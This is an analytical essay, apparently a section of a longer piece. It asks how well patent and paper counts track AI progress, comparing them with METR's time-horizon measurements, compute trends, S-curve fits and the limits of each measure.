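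So patents carry information about progress, but most of it is in how later patents cite them. This is of limited help for tracking AI. An analyst has to wait three years for the citations, so at the end of 2026 the latest complete data cover patents published in 2023. The test also compared different technologies with one another, so it doesn't show whether a rise in one technology's citations comes before a rise in its own improvement rate, which is what someone watching AI would want to know. And because the approach assumes steady exponential improvement, it cannot predict when a technology will reach its limit.

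*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the approach to 1,757 technologies containing 97 percent of American patents. It estimated each technology's improvement rate from the average centrality of its patents, a measure of how often citation paths between older and newer patents pass through them. The estimated rates did not depend strongly on the number of patents in a technology, which fits the weak correlation Benson and Magee found for simple counts. Most of the fastest-improving technologies were software.

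That ranking loosely matched what happened in AI, since the systems that surprised people over the next six years were software. But *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, the research group's published data, gives measured performance for only 30 technologies, so nearly all of the 1,757 rates are extrapolated from those. For AI, the extrapolation relies on patents from companies that file many of them, which leaves out most of the work of OpenAI and Anthropic.

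### How METR measures time horizons

Researchers can also measure capability directly. METR's time horizon is the best known attempt, and it works as follows. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Skilled people attempt them against the clock, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

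ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When the model succeeds half the time, p is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The formula describes a logistic curve over task length, not calendar time, so it does not build in any pattern of growth over the years.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects two common misreadings of time horizons. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had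 mixed results on the rest.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report METR's latest finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in those three years.

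### Why the two series differ

Computing power is part of the explanation. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it grows between 64-fold and about 150-fold in three years. A company that trains a model on a hundred times as much computing power may publish one report about it, or none, so paper counts hardly reflect this growth.

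The leading models also come from very few companies. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists the 15 models that set the frontier of METR's series between February 2019 and November 2025. OpenAI made eleven of them, Anthropic three and xAI one. Tens of thousands of other researchers publish papers that may eventually contribute to those models, but their output could double or halve without changing METR's chart for some time.

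Some of the methods behind those models never appear in print. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw internal evidence but could not publish most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers go faster.

That assessment concerns the last reason, which is that AI systems now do some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main finding, which is that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. In the formula, copies of a model add research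 effort without adding authors to the literature.

Contaldi found that AI's own arXiv categories ran below their earlier trends in the same months, which a forecaster could easily have misread as a slowdown in the field.

Estimates of AI's research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, depend almost entirely on which measure of effort the analyst chooses. METR's original series doubled about every seven months from 2019, or 1.7 times a year, and it now doubles 3.3 times a year, so the rate of progress by this measure has roughly doubled. The number of computer science papers also roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If papers measure effort, productivity has held steady, and ideas in AI are no harder to find than before. If computing power measures effort, productivity has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 30 and 75. The periods do not match exactly, but adjusting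 the dates would not close a gap that large.

### Why the units do not match

The tenfold difference in doubling times doesn't show that capability is growing ten times as fast as the literature, because a doubling of papers and a doubling of time horizon are changes in different quantities.

The length of a time horizon depends on how errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability s, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the longest task it completes half the time has n steps, where sⁿ = 0.5.

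| Steps done correctly | Steps in the longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small improvement, but it multiplies the length of task a model can complete by ten. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Sinha and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and pointed out that even slowing gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length. The table is a simplification, because models can notice and repair their mistakes in real tasks, but it shows that the same improvement can look small or large depending on the unit.

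In METR's formula, the time horizon is 2^(α/β), so each equal step up in ability α doubles it when β stays the same. An exponential rise in hours is then a linear rise in ability, and an analyst could truthfully describe the same test results as either exponential growth or steady progress.

A separate problem is that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the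 exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold for tasks longer than those tested.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Test results can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or leveling off need such a scale, so if Lewis is right, the argument undermines both, including any S-curve fitted to test scores.

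Lewis's argument applies fully to "capability" in general but less to narrower questions. Whether a model can complete a coding job that would take an engineer a day has a definite answer, and that answer changed between 2025 and 2026. Paper counts have the opposite weakness. Their unit is clear, since 2,000 papers is twice 1,000, but they don't measure improvement.

Some of these doubts affect growth rates less than levels, as is also true for papers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically off, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which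 could bias the doubling time too.

### How much of AI the time horizon covers

AI's progress on software tasks with checkable answers may not reflect its progress as a whole. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that three of its measures had accelerated, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Its analysts caution that AI's progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

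METR's November update included work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so these results show lower ability there rather than a plateau.

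Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, Naam's extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

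Several things inflate this gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The 26.7 hours was converted from an index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR. Staff may also hand over tasks that no system could complete as described, a complaint Naam acknowledges. But work inside a company involves unclear instructions and unwritten knowledge that METR's tasks leave out, and METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. The paper count and the 26.7-hour figure are probably both unreliable guides to how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

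### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

Estimating a ceiling from early data is hard even with a direct measure of capability. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons over the years, since small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated February 2026, fits an S-curve to the 15 frontier models up to November 2025. Its three authors, from the University of Pennsylvania, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data. They stressed that they were not offering a forecast and only wanted to show that the data were consistent with a plateau as well as with continued exponential growth.

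The choice of error measure explains much of the difference from METR's exponential. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a model that beats the trend by a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. The sigmoid fit minimises squared errors in minutes, and its typical error is about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. But GPT-4's time horizon was only about 4 minutes, so early models hardly affect this fit and the last dozen months determine the curve. A sigmoid fitted mainly to a short stretch of recent data tends to place its midpoint near the present.

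The published figures also limit how high the fitted ceiling could be. With 15 models and that average error, the curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a time horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was at most about 157 minutes at that date. It had already passed half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be below 2 × 157 minutes, or about 5.2 hours. The table compares this limit with the later measurements and with a seven-month doubling time carried forward from GPT-5.

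| Published | Model | Measured time horizon | Seven-month doubling from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.3 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | 10.6 hours |

Before the paper appeared, Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached the highest ceiling the fit allows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling. METR enlarged its set of tasks between estimates, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Predictions from METR's old seven-month trend were also much too low.

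The paper's preferred model treats an AI model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves rather than as a single one. One curve is for the base model, and the other is for the training that teaches it to reason through a problem before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

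The paper proves that a product of several sigmoids grows exponentially while all of them are in their early phase, because each is then growing exponentially and their growth rates add. When one saturates, it stops adding to the growth rate and the product grows more slowly. The product can look exponential for a long time, but its percentage growth should decline step by step as the sigmoids saturate.

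METR's series has sped up instead, with its doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6. A defender can reply that a new technology has joined the product, perhaps AI's own contribution to research. The paper allows for this, since it predicts a plateau only if there are no further breakthroughs. Jin and colleagues attached the same condition to their forecast of a fading third wave of AI systems, which makes both forecasts hard to refute.

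Exponential forecasts have done better so far, though with some luck. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the measurement of Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the set of tasks is new and companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, it suggests that the 12-hour measurement in February changed opinions more than such a noisy figure should have.

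Scores on a fixed test also flatten once models solve nearly all of its tasks, even if the models keep improving. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set contained too few tasks that long. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to flattened scores would be measuring the limit of the test.

### What counts measure well

Counts are still good evidence on questions where publishing or patenting is itself the activity of interest, and the clearest case is the entry of new researchers. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) gathered 116,813 AI preprints that arXiv received between 1993 and 2019 and used author identifiers to distinguish their 157,856 authors. Of these authors, 46,097, or 29 percent, first appeared in 2019. Some had surely published elsewhere before, and arXiv's growing popularity inflates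 the number, but tests of AI systems would not reveal this influx at all. Author counts are also a better input than paper counts for models of research effort, because AI writing tools affect them less.

Counts also show researchers moving between topics. Tang and colleagues sorted the preprints into nine subfields by topic words. In 2019 authors posted a deep-learning preprint every 0.87 hours and 3.8 AI preprints an hour overall, so deep learning made up about 30 percent of the total. Its rate had risen 1,064-fold since 1994, compared with 148-fold for all AI preprints, so its share had grown about sevenfold. A share like this is more reliable than a total because arXiv's spread to new users raises both the numerator and the denominator, though changes in vocabulary can still distort it.

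Patents are convenient for comparing countries and companies because each one names its applicant. After allowing for subsidies, the AI Index's figure for China's share of AI patents indicates where applicants seek protection. In IFI CLAIMS's company ranking, the three largest filers in 2025, Samsung, Huawei and Google, together account for less than 3 percent of AI applications worldwide. Patenting in AI is spread over very many organisations, while only three developers made every model on METR's frontier up to November 2025. Patent shares are therefore a poor guide to who leads in capability, but they do show how many firms are trying to own part of the technology.

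Paper counts may be best suited to measuring the spread of AI into other sciences. A biologist who publishes a paper that uses AI has adopted it, so when Hao and colleagues counted the biology papers that use AI, they measured adoption directly. An S-curve is also easier to justify here than for the AI literature itself, because the share of a field's papers that use AI cannot exceed 100%.
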